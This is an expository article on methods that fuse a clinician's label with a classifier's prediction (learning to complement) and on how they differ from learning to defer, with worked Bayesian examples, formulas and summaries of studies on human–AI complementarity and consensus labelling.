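# Learning to Complement: Combining Clinician and AI Predictions in Diagnosis

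## What it means to combine a human and a model prediction, and how deferral differs

Learning to complement (L2C) is a family of machine-learning methods that combine a person's prediction and a model's prediction about the same case into a single decision. Most of the work concerns classification, which assigns each case to one of a fixed set of classes. Much of it uses medical images, so the person is often a radiologist or a pathologist. A related and better-studied family, learning to defer (L2D), selects either the model or the person to decide each case alone. The two are easy to confuse, partly because researchers in both areas use the word "complement".

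### Three ways to decide one case

Chaoyang, a typical dataset for this research, contains pathology images in four classes, with labels from three experts on every training image. *L2CU* (Pitawela, Carneiro and Chen, 2026) uses it, among other datasets, to test an L2C method. In an invented example of the same kind, an image, $x$, shows a piece of bowel tissue that could be classed as normal, serrated lesion, adenoma or adenocarcinoma. A pathologist gives it the human label, $h$, of "serrated lesion". A classifier, a program that maps an image to one of the classes, assigns probabilities of 5% to normal, 38% to serrated lesion, 47% to adenoma and 10% to adenocarcinoma. Nobody knows the true class, $y$, when the decision is made.

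Zhang, Masroor and colleagues (2026), in *People-Centred Medical Image Analysis via Fairness-Aware Human–AI Cooperation*, list three ways to proceed. The model can decide alone, which gives adenoma, the pathologist can decide alone, which gives serrated lesion, or a further computation can combine the image $x$ and the pathologist's label $h$ into a joint prediction, $m(x,h)$.

The joint prediction depends on how each party tends to err. If this pathologist has hardly ever written "serrated lesion" when the tissue was an adenoma, the label is strong evidence, and because the model only slightly preferred adenoma, the joint answer should be serrated lesion. If the pathologist often makes that mistake, the label adds little and the joint answer may still be adenoma. The joint answer can even be a class that neither party named. Pitawela and colleagues found that their system was right when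 the human and the model were both wrong in 0.13% of decisions on Chaoyang and 4.29% on a set of small clothing pictures.

In all of these methods, software combines the predictions after the clinician has given a label. Joint prediction therefore differs from showing the clinician the model's output as advice and leaving the decision to them. *Should I stay or should I show?* (2026) treats advice as a separate line of research, which includes the question of when to show the advice at all. It describes an experiment by Noti and Chen on pretrial risk assessment, in which people predicted better when the system showed its risk score only in cases where it predicted the score would be more accurate than their own first estimate.

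Some systems add a gating model, which selects who takes part in the decision for each case. In plain deferral it is called the rejector, because it "rejects" the classifier for the cases it sends to a human. Coverage and collaboration cost describe how much human work a system uses. Coverage is the share of cases that the model decides without human input, and collaboration cost is usually measured as the number of human labels the system requests.

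### The utility of the team

Wilder, Horvitz and Kamar (2020), in *Learning to Complement Humans*, put these pieces into one formula. The system sees the image and decides whether to ask the human. Write $q(x)=1$ if it asks and $q(x)=0$ if it does not. Let $u(y,\hat y)$ be the utility of answering $\hat y$ when the truth is $y$; the simplest choice is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, though one can also penalise a missed cancer more heavily than a false alarm. Asking costs $c$. The goal is to make the following average as large as possible over new cases:

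$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y,h)}\Big[\,q(x)\,\big(u(y,m(x,h))-c\big)\;+\;(1-q(x))\,u(y,m(x))\,\Big]$$

If the system queries the human, the team's utility is that of the joint prediction minus the cost of the query. Otherwise, it is the utility of the model's own prediction, $m(x)$. Wilder and colleagues point out that ordinary supervised learning optimizes only this last term, as if there were no human to query.

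Suppose that, on a certain kind of image, the model alone is right 80 times in 100 and the joint prediction is right 92 times in 100. Asking the pathologist then adds 0.12 to the expected utility of each such case, so it is worthwhile whenever the cost of asking, $c$, is below 0.12. Setting $c$ is awkward because it is in the same units as the benefit. A $c$ of 0.05 means that the hospital would accept five more wrong diagnoses per hundred cases to spare its pathologists a hundred readings.

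One can avoid specifying that exchange rate by fixing a budget. Pugnana, De Toni and colleagues (2025), in *To Ask or Not to Ask*, let the system consult the expert on at most a share $\beta$ of cases, so $\beta=0.2$ means coverage of at least 80%.

The formula does not specify how $m(x,h)$ uses the human's label. If it returns the label unchanged, so that $m(x,h)=h$, then asking the human means letting the human decide, and the formula describes deferral. Pugnana and colleagues also conclude, in their own notation, that deferral is the special case in which the combined model uses only the expert's answer.

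### Learning to defer

Deferral grew out of an older idea, the classifier with a reject option. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues, 2022) traces that idea to work by Chow in 1970. Such a classifier may decline to answer but incurs a fixed penalty each time, so the sensible policy is to answer when confidence is high and decline otherwise. This formulation does not cover what happens to declined cases.

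Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2018), in *Predict Responsibly*, brought it inside. In their set-up the model either predicts or outputs PASS, and after a PASS the system's answer is whatever a downstream decision-maker decides. With $s=1$ standing for PASS, the output of the whole system is

$$\hat Y=(1-s)\,\hat Y_{\text{model}}+s\,\hat Y_{\text{human}}$$

The designer can control the model and the choice of $s$ but not the human, who may be biased or inconsistent and may also have information the model lacks. When a case is passed to the human, the loss is the human's error on that case, whereas the older theory used a constant. Madras and colleagues prove that the reject option is the special case of deferral in which the human does equally well on every case.

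Madras and colleagues use a medical example to show why deferral should depend on the doctor's accuracy as well as the model's confidence. Suppose a model for detecting melanoma is poor at detecting melanomas without pigment. A rule based on confidence alone would pass all of those cases to the doctor. If the doctor is even worse at them, the model should answer despite its uncertainty. On diseases the doctor knows well, the model should pass more often than its own confidence would suggest. They tested the idea on simulated decision-makers that were highly accurate, strongly biased, or unreliable on some subgroups, so their results concern the method and not the behaviour of actual doctors.

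Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, gave the problem the form that most later work uses. There is a classifier $m(x)$ and a rejector $r(x)$, which is 1 when the system defers. The error of the system is

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\mathbb{1}[m(x)\neq y]\;\mathbb{1}[r(x)=0]\;+\;\mathbb{1}[h\neq y]\;\mathbb{1}[r(x)=1]\Big]$$

where $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 if it is false. The best possible rule is easy to write down. The classifier picks the most probable class, and the rejector defers whenever the probability of that class is no higher than the probability that the human is right on such a case. In the bowel example the classifier's top class has 47%. If those figures are accurate and pathologists get images like this one right 70% of the time, the system should defer. The rejector makes this choice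 before anyone has read the image, so it can use what a pathologist is likely to get right but not what the pathologist in fact wrote.

Training a classifier and a rejector to behave this way takes an indirect route. The error above is a count, and a count moves in jumps: a slight change to the model's parameters usually flips no decision at all, so the usual training method, which follows the slope of the error downhill, finds no slope to follow. The two components also depend on each other, since the cases that the classifier most needs to get right are the ones that the rejector will keep. Training the classifier first and the rejector afterwards ignores this. Mozannar and Sontag sketch a case with two groups of patients, where the expert is perfect on the larger group and the classifier can only draw a straight line. If the classifier tries to fit everybody, its line separates neither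 group well. If it leaves the larger group to the expert, it can fit the smaller one about as well as anything could. So they replace the count with a surrogate loss, a smooth stand-in that never falls below the true error and has its minimum at the same classifier and rejector. (The technical name for that last property is consistency.) Their surrogate treats "defer" as one more class beside the diagnoses. If $p_k(x)$ is the probability that the network puts on option $k$, the loss on one training case is

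$$-\log p_y(x)\;-\;\mathbb{1}[h=y]\,\log p_{\text{defer}}(x)$$

The first term pushes the network towards the true class. The second pushes it towards deferring, but only in cases where the human was right. Over many cases, the best value for each diagnosis is proportional to its probability, and the best value for "defer" is proportional, by the same factor, to the probability that the human is right. Picking the option with the largest value therefore reproduces the ideal rule.

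That guarantee assumes a search over every possible function, but real models can represent only some of them. In *Who Should Predict?*, Mozannar, Lang and colleagues (2023) built a synthetic problem that a linear classifier and a linear rejector can solve without error, and every earlier method they tried failed to find a good pair. This is partly because the problem is computationally hard. They proved that, even when a perfect linear pair exists, no efficient algorithm can reliably find one that does appreciably better than a coin toss, unless a widely believed conjecture about computational difficulty is false. They offer an exact solver for problems of moderate size and a new surrogate loss for larger ones.

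The most obvious aim of deferral is to save clinicians' time. If the model handles the images on which it is at least as good as the pathologist, the pathologist reads fewer images and the total number of errors can also fall. Mozannar and colleagues add a psychological reason. When people get a second opinion from a model, they tend to rely on it even where it is wrong, and the two together rarely do better than the better one alone. Deferral prevents this reliance by having either the person or the model decide each case.

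Deferral also leaves one party clearly responsible for each decision, either the model (and whoever put it into use) or the clinician. This follows from the set-up, though its inventors wrote mainly about accuracy, workload and fairness. Clear responsibility is attractive in a hospital, where someone may later have to explain a diagnosis, whereas a joint prediction may produce a final answer that no person gave.

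### Deferral and joint prediction side by side

| | Learning to defer | Learning to complement |
|---|---|---|
| What comes out | The model's class or the clinician's label, unchanged | A new prediction computed from both |
| When the system needs a human label | Only on the cases it defers | On every case that gets a joint prediction |
| What training optimises | The error of whichever party decides, plus any charge for asking | The error of the joint prediction, often with no charge for asking |
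| If the clinician is wrong | The deferred case comes out wrong | The joint prediction may still be right |

An extreme example from Pugnana and colleagues shows how much the difference in output can matter. A patient has one of four possible diagnoses, and two yes-or-no facts together determine which. The model receives only one fact, say a summary of the vital signs, and the physician learns only the other, from talking to the patient. Each fact narrows the four diagnoses to two, so the model and the physician must each guess, and each is right half the time. A rejector given only the vital signs can't do better than half either, whichever of the two it picks, while a model given both facts is right every time.

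In their version the physician passes on the fact itself, but in this example a label alone would work just as well. The physician always guesses one of the two diagnoses that fit the patient's story, so even a wrong guess reveals the story. Deferral discards that information. In practice, readers and models mostly look at the same image, so the gain from combining them will be much smaller than in an example designed to show it.

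Deferral can save more of the clinician's time than combining predictions does. Without a gating model, an L2C system needs a human reading of every image, so its coverage is zero and it saves no readings. Zhang and colleagues complain that most L2C methods ignore the human effort that collaboration takes, and they think this has held back practical use. One response is to build systems that choose among all three ways of deciding. Deferral, however, saves time only once the system is running. Leitão and colleagues stress that training a deferral system requires a human prediction on every training case, including the easy ones that the system is meant to keep away from people. In their example, fraud analysts hired to review the hardest few per cent of purchases would have to review the rest as well to train the system.

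The last row of the table needs some care, because a computation that can overrule a wrong label can also overrule a right one. Pitawela and colleagues measured how often each happens. On Chaoyang, they generated test labels from the real experts' estimated error patterns and averaged the results for two such simulated readers. The joint model corrected 96.8% of the wrong labels and made 4.5% of the right ones wrong. They also report that accuracy rose from 85.8% to 98.8%, which is inconsistent with the second rate, because losing 4.5% of the right labels would by itself keep accuracy below 97%. Their figures for a set of everyday photographs are consistent, with 95.4% of wrong labels corrected and 0.4% of right ones made wrong. The joint model therefore seems to improve accuracy overall, but the exact rates for pathology are unreliable.

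With deferral, no clinician looks at the images the model classifies itself, so if the model is confident and wrong, nothing in the system can catch the mistake.

### Two senses of "complement"

Quite a few papers with "complement" in the title are about deferral. *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans* (Charusaie, Mozannar and colleagues, 2022) uses the word for a classifier that is good where the human is weak. Because the classifier has limited capacity and the human will handle some of the cases, training should focus on the others. The final answer in each case still comes from either the human or the classifier. *Learning Complementary Policies for Human-AI Teams* (2023) uses "complementary" similarly. In one of its tests, on recorded human annotations, the team did better than either the human or the algorithm alone when each human decision carried a small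 penalty. Once the penalty went above 0.3, the system stopped consulting people, which is sensible for a deferral system but doesn't fit the word "complementary" well.

In the other sense, to complement is to combine two predictions about the same case. Pitawela et al. and Zhang et al. both use "learning to complement" this way. *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) makes the same distinction without relying on the word "complement". It contrasts deferral, which allocates cases between models and experts, with its own method, which merges the human's and the model's sets of candidate answers into one.

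Wilder and colleagues, whose title gave L2C its name, use both deferral and combination. Their formula allows a joint prediction, but in one of their two groups of methods they set $m(x,h)=h$ because this worked better in their experiments, which reduces those methods to deferral. The other group keeps a separate model that predicts the true class from both the image and the human's answer, so it makes a joint prediction.

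A classifier that is complementary in Charusaie's sense can be poorly suited to fusion. Leitão and colleagues observe that once a classifier specialises in the cases it keeps, it learns almost nothing from those it defers, and its output on them is useless even as advice to the clinician. Fusion needs a usable model prediction on those same cases, so a hospital can't expect to turn a well-trained deferral system into a joint predictor just by adding a step that merges the clinician's and the model's predictions.

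From here on, "learning to complement" (L2C) means fusing a human prediction with a model prediction. A model in a deferral system that focuses on cases where the human is weak is called a "complementary classifier".

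## When a joint prediction can beat both the clinician and the model

A joint prediction justifies the extra reading only if it is more accurate than either the clinician or the model alone, on the same cases and by the same measure. Researchers call this complementarity. Combining two predictions doesn't guarantee it, and Bayes' rule shows the conditions it requires.

### What the human label has to add

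Let $p$ be the model's whole output on a case, meaning its list of probabilities for the classes, and let $a$ and $b$ be any two of those classes. Once the human label $h$ is in, the odds of $a$ against $b$ are

$$\frac{P(y=a\mid h,p)}{P(y=b\mid h,p)}=\frac{P(y=a\mid p)}{P(y=b\mid p)}\times\frac{P(h\mid y=a,\,p)}{P(h\mid y=b,\,p)}$$

The first factor on the right is the odds from the model alone. The second is how many times as often the human gives this label when the truth is $a$ as when it is $b$, among cases with the same model output. If that ratio is 1 for every pair of classes, the label adds no information about the true class beyond the model's output, so it can't improve the prediction, however accurate the human is in general.

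The clinician's label also has to be informative enough to change the model's answer. In the bowel example, the model gave 47% to adenoma and 38% to serrated lesion. The pathologist's "serrated lesion" label reverses that order only if, among cases with the same model output, pathologists use it at least 1.24 times (47 divided by 38) as often for serrated lesions as for adenomas. A less informative label changes the probabilities but not the answer, so accuracy stays the same.

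The extra information can come from outside the image. Charusaie and colleagues give the example of chest X-rays, where the clinician may have the patient's medical records and the model has only the image. It can also come from the image itself, if a person sees something the model has missed. If neither is the case, the human's label is only a noisy function of an image from which the model has already extracted everything, and the ratio is 1. Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, point out that a human can outdo the best possible predictor from the image only by knowing something that isn't in the image. Actual classifiers fall short of that predictor, so combining a pathologist's prediction with a model's can still improve on both, even when they use the same slide.

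The ratio is hard to estimate because it depends on the model's output as well as on the truth. In *Combining Human Predictions with Model Probabilities via Confusion Matrices and Calibration*, Kerrigan, Smyth and Steyvers assume that, for a given true class, the human's label is independent of the model's output, so the ratio can be calculated from an ordinary confusion matrix. Nalisnick and colleagues prove that this assumption fails as the model approaches the best possible predictor, and that the combined probabilities then become increasingly miscalibrated. In the extreme case, suppose the model gives a 70% probability of disease, which is the best estimate possible from the image, and a clinician with an overall accuracy of 85% agrees with the model. The confusion matrix would raise the probability to 93%, but the correct figure is still 70% because the clinician's agreement repeats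 evidence already included in the model's prediction.

When people receive advice, they treat it as independent of their own evidence even when the two overlap, a mistake known as correlation neglect. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models a person who makes this mistake with an AI's evidence. In that model, the joint prediction can beat both the person and the AI only if their information doesn't overlap too much. With too much overlap, an improving AI becomes good enough to replace the person before it becomes good enough to help them.

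### A two-class case where fusion only matches deferral

Suppose the only classes are "disease" and "healthy". A clinician is right 85% of the time, regardless of the true class or the model's output. A calibrated model assigns its top class a probability of 95% on half of the cases and 70% on the other half, so its overall accuracy is 82.5%.

When the clinician and the model agree, the joint prediction is the class they both chose. When they disagree, the clinician's label shifts the odds towards the clinician's class by a factor of 85/15, or about 5.7. In the half of cases where the model is confident, the odds for its class start at 95 to 5, or 19, so that class still has a 77% probability of being correct after the disagreement. In the other half, the odds start at only 70 to 30, or about 2.3, so the clinician's class has a 71% probability of being correct. The best joint rule therefore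 uses the model's class in the first half and the clinician's in the second. It is right in 90% of cases, more often than either the clinician or the model alone.

But that rule amounts to deferral. A rejector that sends the clinician only the half of cases the model is unsure about also reaches 90%, and the clinician reads half as many cases.

This result follows from having only two classes and a single human label. For any given model output, the label can take only two values, so a joint rule has four options: answer "disease" regardless, answer "healthy" regardless, repeat the human's label, or reverse it. Deferral can do the first three. Reversing the label helps only where disease is more likely than not when the human says "healthy" and less likely than not when the human says "disease". Readers that bad on a recognisable kind of image must be rare. The argument holds however misses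 are weighted against false alarms.

This assumes an ideal rejector. Nalisnick and colleagues prove that a rejector needs probabilities fine-grained enough to distinguish the cases the clinician handles better from those the model handles better. If the clinician relies on information the system can't observe, some excess error will probably remain however long the system is trained.

Even in this example, fusion separates more certain cases from less certain ones in a way that deferral doesn't. On the unsure half, the joint probability of the chosen class is 93% when the clinician and the model agree and 71% when they disagree. Deferral returns a label that is right 85% of the time and doesn't distinguish the two situations. A hospital that can order another test in doubtful cases could use the joint probability to decide when to order one. It would then be choosing among three actions,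 and the four-option argument would no longer apply.

### Two readers who seldom raise false alarms

Symmetric errors are a special case. Suppose instead that the clinician and the model each answer yes or no, with a sensitivity of 0.75 (each detects 75% of diseased patients) and a specificity of 0.99 (each clears 99% of healthy people). Suppose also that their errors are independent given the patient's true disease status. A rule that diagnoses disease if either says yes misses a diseased patient only if both miss the disease, which has probability $0.25^2$, so its sensitivity is 0.9375. It clears a healthy person only if both do, so its specificity is $0.99^2$, or 0.9801.

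If half of the patients have the disease, the joint prediction is 95.9% accurate, compared with 87% for either reader alone. The gain is large because a "yes" from either reader is much stronger evidence than a "no".

In screening, where perhaps 1% of people have the disease, the same rule lowers accuracy. For 10,000 people, 100 of them diseased, the expected results are:

| Rule | Diseased people found | False alarms | Accuracy |
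|---|---|---|---|
| One reader alone | 75 | 99 | 98.8% |
| Disease if either reader says so | 94 | 197 | 98.0% |
| Disease if both readers say so | 56 | 1 | 99.6% |

Bayes' rule, applied with starting odds of 1 to 99, selects the last row. One "yes" and one "no" raise the odds of disease only to about 1 to 5, which is too low to diagnose it. The best joint rule for accuracy changes at a prevalence of about 5%. A combination can still be complementary in accuracy at 1%, but it misses 44 of the 100 diseased people, so a screening programme would hardly want it. Compared with one reader, the "either" rule finds 19 more diseased people but raises 98 more false alarms. It is the better choice if a missed case is more than about five times as bad as a false alarm. A combination can be complementary on a test set where half of the images show disease and harmful in the clinic, even if neither reader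 has changed.

These gains are over the clinician or the model alone, and deferral can match them. To reproduce the "either" rule, the system accepts the model's positives and passes all other cases to the clinician, which is 62% of cases at 50% prevalence. To reproduce the "both" rule at 1% prevalence, it passes on only the model's positives, about 174 people out of 10,000.

### Where fusion beats deferral

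With more than two classes, fusion can gain from a label that is wrong, as in the four-diagnosis example from Pugnana and colleagues.

The clinician's stated confidence helps even with two classes. Suppose the clinician who is right 85% of the time marks each label as confident or hesitant, independently of the model's output. Three quarters of the labels are confident, and 95% of those are right, compared with 55% of the hesitant ones. On the half of the cases where the model gives its top class a probability of only 70%, the joint rule now accepts confident labels and replaces hesitant ones with the model's class. Accuracy on that half rises from 85% to 88.75%, and overall accuracy rises from 90% to 91.9%. A rejector can't use the clinician's confidence this way, because it chooses between the clinician and the model before the clinician has looked at the case.

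In *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (2022), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues had 145 people label distorted photographs of everyday objects in 16 classes and rate their confidence as low, medium or high. Five image classifiers labelled the same 4,800 pictures. Adding the confidence ratings to a combination that already used the person's label and the classifier's probabilities raised accuracy from 70.7% to 72.2% on the most distorted pictures, but only from 92.5% to 92.7% on the least distorted. The gains are modest, but the ratings take people almost no effort to give.

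Using several clinicians can also improve accuracy. Suppose two clinicians label the unsure half of the cases, each is right 85% of the time, and their errors are independent. Their label stands if they agree, and the model breaks the tie if they disagree. This rule is right in 90.1% of those cases, compared with 85% for one clinician. Independence is an optimistic assumption, since people who look at the same image tend to find the same things hard.

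### Correlated errors and unequal accuracy

*Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* (2024) says that for a team to beat its members, their confidence must track their accuracy and they must not make the same errors. In the two-reader example, if the readers' errors have a correlation of 0.4 within both the diseased and healthy groups, both readers miss the same patient more often, and the accuracy of the "either" rule at 50% prevalence drops from 95.9% to 92.3%. That removes exactly 40% of the gain, and perfect correlation would remove all of it.

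Steyvers and colleagues give a formula that covers unequal accuracy as well. In their model each party has a score for every class, and the score for the true class is higher on average than the others. Let $d_H$ and $d_M$ be the size of that advantage for the human and the machine, measured in units of the noise in the scores, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between the two parties' noise. The best combination of their scores then has an advantage $r$ given by

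$$r^2=\frac{d_H^2+d_M^2-2\rho\,d_H d_M}{1-\rho^2}$$

and its accuracy increases with $r$. Two humans of equal ability form a pair with $r^2=2d_H^2/(1+\rho_{HH})$, and the same expression with the machine's values covers two machines.

Their definition of complementarity is unusual: the human–machine pair must beat a pair of humans and a pair of machines. That suits a manager who has to decide whether a second opinion should come from a colleague or from software. For the comparison with a single human, one can subtract $d_H^2$ from the formula, which leaves

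$$r^2-d_H^2=\frac{(d_M-\rho\,d_H)^2}{1-\rho^2}$$

This is never negative, and it is zero when the machine's advantage is exactly $\rho$ times the human's. Here is what it implies for a two-class problem in which the human alone is right 92.1% of the time:

| Correlation $\rho$ | Pair's accuracy if the model alone reaches 92.1% | Pair's accuracy if the model alone reaches 76.0% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97.7% | 94.3% |
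| 0.4 | 95.5% | 92.3% |
| 0.5 | 94.9% | 92.1% |
| 0.8 | 93.2% | 94.3% |

With equally good partners, correlation steadily reduces the gain. With a weak partner, a moderate correlation eliminates it. The last entry reverses this trend, which looks odd but follows from the formula. If a poor model shares most of the human's noise, its scores mainly measure that noise, and an ideal combination can subtract it. Steyvers and colleagues note the same reversal. It probably has little practical value, because it requires very accurate estimates of $\rho$ and the other parameters. It also requires the human's graded score for every class, and a clinician normally gives only one label.

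In the experiment, the correlation was about 0.4 between a human and a classifier, about 0.7 between two humans, and 0.65 to 0.75 between two classifiers. Humans and classifiers therefore made more independent errors than two humans or two classifiers did, and pairing a person with a somewhat less accurate classifier could work better than pairing them with a second human. But this worked only within a fairly narrow range of accuracy differences. A human paired with AlexNet, the weakest classifier, did not always beat two humans. Even with zero correlation between human and machine, the formula still limits how large the accuracy difference can be.

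### What calibration alone can't guarantee

All of these calculations use facts about how the two parties behave together. One might hope to do without them, say by having each party report an honest probability and then following the more confident one. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, prove that no such rule is safe. The assumptions of their theorem are these:

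- There are two classes, and the measure is plain accuracy.
- Each party gives calibrated probabilities.
- A fixed rule, with no randomness, turns those probabilities into a class.
- The rule has to work for every possible way in which the parties' predictions and the truth could be related.

Under these assumptions, any rule that never does worse than the *least* accurate party must essentially always follow the same party. The one exception is when another party gives a probability of exactly 0 or 1 (95% isn't enough). Overriding is safe then because a calibrated party that is certain can't be wrong.

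The proof constructs bad cases for any given rule, and a small version shows how a rule can do worse than either party alone. Suppose 3 of 17 patients are healthy. The model can't distinguish those 3 from 12 of the diseased patients, so it gives all 15 an 80% chance of disease, and it is certain about the other 2. The clinician can't distinguish the 3 healthy patients from those other 2, so she gives these 5 a 40% chance of disease, and she is certain about the 12. Both are calibrated. For the 3 healthy patients, the model is 80% confident of disease and the clinician is 60% confident of no disease, so the rule "follow the more confident" gives the wrong diagnosis for all 3. The model alone also makes 3 errors, while the clinician alone makes 2. If we add 17 more patients with the roles of model and clinician swapped, the rule makes 6 errors over all 34 and each party alone makes 5. Averaging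 the two probabilities also produces 6 errors.

In the same example, the patient is healthy whenever one party is at 80% and the other at 40%. Anyone with records of both predictions and the true diagnosis in past cases would notice this and make no errors. Peng and colleagues also conclude that collaboration needs either independent errors or knowledge, learned from data, of how the parties behave jointly. The theorem is therefore no objection to L2C, which learns from such data, but it is an objection to methods that don't. It leaves open what happens with more than two classes, and it doesn't carry over to every measure, since under squared error, averaging the probabilities is never worse than the worst party.

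Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, study an intermediate case in which the decision-maker has partial knowledge. A person forecasts a quantity and also sees an AI's forecast. They know how good their own forecasts are and how the two forecasts vary together, but not how closely the AI's forecasts follow the truth. For example, a scientist can get a thousand predictions from a language model in an afternoon, but running the experiments to check them takes years. Byun and Wilder prove that a combined forecast is guaranteed to improve on the person's alone if the AI's forecast has at least a known covariance $\delta$ with the truth and the two parties' errors are uncorrelated or negatively correlated. The combined forecast is the person's forecast plus a small multiple of the part of the AI's forecast that the person's doesn't already predict.

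If the errors may be positively correlated, a guaranteed gain exists only if

$$\gamma<\delta\,\frac{\operatorname{Var}(\phi_H\mid\theta)}{\operatorname{Var}(\phi_H)}$$

where $\phi_H$ is the person's forecast, $\theta$ is the truth and $\gamma$ is the largest covariance the errors might have. The fraction is the share of the forecast's variance that is noise. For a forecaster whose forecasts are one-fifth noise, $\gamma$ has to be below a fifth of $\delta$, so the better the human, the less shared error is tolerable. Above the limit, the person can't be sure that the remainder points towards the truth.

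Byun and Wilder extend the guarantee for negatively correlated errors to yes-or-no decisions about whether to invest in a project. For these decisions, the joint rule is never worse on average than the person's own best rule. The guarantee does not contradict Peng and colleagues, because it assumes something about the parties' joint behaviour. It does not fully establish complementarity, because it compares the joint rule only with the human and not with the AI.

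In practice, human and model errors can be positively correlated. Using OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini, Byun and Wilder found a correlation with human errors of 0.22 for predictions of social-science experiments and 0.96 for a general forecasting benchmark. The second figure may be unreliable, because the human and model forecasts on that benchmark both had squared errors of about 0.5, twice what one gets by answering 50% to every yes-or-no question. A fault in matching forecasts to outcomes could explain such large errors and would also raise the correlation. Byun and Wilder also tried prompts meant to make the model think differently from people. Only an instruction to reason as a contrarian made the correlation negative, and only on the social-science predictions. The combined forecast then had about 6% less squared error than the best use of the human forecast alone.

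### How much room recent models leave

Two 2026 studies measured how much combining human and AI predictions could improve on either alone in tasks related to AI oversight, such as checking facts and detecting deception. Neither study concerns medicine, and both recruited lay people online, so a specialist reading images could have more to add than their participants did.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani et al., 2026) compared more than 420 people with GPT-5-mini. On the test questions, the model was right 68.9% of the time and the majority of the human raters 49.9%. The model was wrong and the humans right on only 8.9% of the questions. The best combination chose between the two answers according to their confidence and was right 69.3% of the time. The study is too small to distinguish that 0.4-point gain over the model alone from zero. Xu and colleagues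 estimated that they had about a 5% chance of detecting such an effect.

The formula from Steyvers and colleagues predicts little benefit from combining predictions when the gap in accuracy is as large as 19 points. Many of the questions that the model got wrong were also hard for people. The model's confidence was also a poor guide to which answers needed replacing. On the deception tasks, it was no better than chance at separating the model's right answers from its wrong ones.

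But the accuracy gap can't be the whole explanation. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected judgements from 416 raters on 3,957 items, chosen so that both people and models would make mistakes. Groups of three raters were right on 62.5% of the items and Anthropic's Sonnet model on 65.3%, so their accuracy was nearly equal. Only the humans were right on 12.7% of the items, and only the model on 15.5%. Always choosing the correct answer when they differed would have given 78.0% accuracy. The errors of humans and models were also less correlated (0.41) than those of Sonnet and Google's Gemini (0.60), which agrees with the older results on photographs.

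Despite this room for improvement, Shi and colleagues found no average gain across 260 configurations of datasets, confidence signals and pairings. Even with the best selection rule for each configuration, picked after seeing the test results, accuracy was on average 0.3 points below that of the better single source. Some configurations did improve on the better source, but mostly by far less than was possible.

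Ferrario (2026), in *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, proves that a rule which only selects among the given predictions can never beat the best of them case by case. No selection rule could therefore exceed 78%, and even the best one usually falls well short of that limit. In the first two-class example above, the clinician or the model is right in 97.4% of cases, but the best possible rule reaches 90%, because nothing in the label or the model's output shows which party is right in the remaining disagreements. A large share of items that at least one party gets right proves only that the errors differ. To benefit from that difference, the system also needs a signal that predicts who is wrong, and the signals in this study were weak. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, stated confidence scored 0.73 for Sonnet at separating right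 answers from wrong ones, and agreement among the human raters scored 0.64.

Shi and colleagues also found that showing people the model's suggestions made their errors more like the model's. On items that Sonnet got wrong, raters' accuracy was 36.7% without help and 20.6% when they saw a list of the model's candidate answers, although their overall accuracy hardly changed. The comparison was observational, but a drop that large is a good reason to record the clinician's label before showing the model's output.

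## Collecting clinicians' readings and reference labels

A fusion method learns from past cases how a clinician and a model behave jointly. For each case, it needs the model's output, a label the clinician gave without seeing that output, and a reference label that stands in for the true class. The model's output takes almost no effort to obtain, but the clinician's label and the reference label both take specialists' time.

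The model's output has to come from images it did not train on. A neural network can partly memorise its training images, so it looks more accurate on them than it is. Suppose it gets 99% of its training images right but only 82% of new ones. A fusion step fitted to the training images would learn that the model is nearly always right, and would hardly ever follow the clinician. The usual remedy is cross-validation, which splits the images into five parts, trains a network on four and uses it to predict the fifth. This is repeated with a different part held out each time, until every image has a prediction from a network that was not trained on it.

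### Biopsy, follow-up or consensus

The best reference labels come from evidence separate from the reading, such as a biopsy or a few years of follow-up to see whether a suspected cancer grew. Neither the clinician nor the model contributes to these labels, so they don't favour either one.

Doctors mostly order biopsies for patients who already look ill. If a patient has a biopsy only when the clinician calls the scan suspicious, every cancer the clinician missed is left out of the data, and the clinician's sensitivity on the remaining cases is 100%. Dervovic and Cashmore, in *Model Evaluation in the Dark*, warn that leaving out unlabelled cases can bias an evaluation, especially when the chance that a label is missing depends on what the label would have been. They use multiple imputation, which fills in the missing labels many times with plausible values and recomputes the performance measure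 each time. The spread of the results shows how much uncertainty the missing labels add to the measure.

Many images have no definitive answer. Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage-Constrained Human-AI Cooperation with Multiple Experts*, note that medical datasets may lack a final pathology result and contain only experts' opinions. For bowel tissue, the pathologist's reading is normally the final result, so researchers can check it only against other pathologists' readings. In such cases they use a consensus label, an estimate of the true class based on several fallible readings.

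### How CROWDLAB builds a consensus label

Several L2C systems get their consensus labels from a method by Goh, Tkachenko and Mueller (2022), in *CROWDLAB*. It treats a classifier as one more annotator, and works as follows:

1. Take a majority vote on each image.
2. Train a classifier on the voted labels, using cross-validation, so that every image gets held-out class probabilities.
3. Turn each human label into probabilities too. Let $P$ be the average share of annotators who agree with the vote, counting only images with more than one label. A label puts $P$ on the class it names and divides $1-P$ equally among the others.
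4. Estimate how far to trust each annotator and the classifier.
5. Average all the probabilities with those weights. The class with the highest average is the consensus label, and that average is its quality score.

The weights in step 4 compare each party with a lazy annotator who always gives the commonest class and matches the vote on a share $A_0$ of the images. If annotator $j$ agrees with the other annotators at a rate $s_j$, the classifier matches the vote at a rate $A_M$, and the average image has $\bar n$ labels, then

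$$w_j=1-\frac{1-s_j}{1-A_0},\qquad w_M=\Big(1-\frac{1-A_M}{1-A_0}\Big)\sqrt{\bar n}$$

An annotator who does no better than the lazy annotator gets a weight of 0, and one who always agrees with the others gets a weight of 1.

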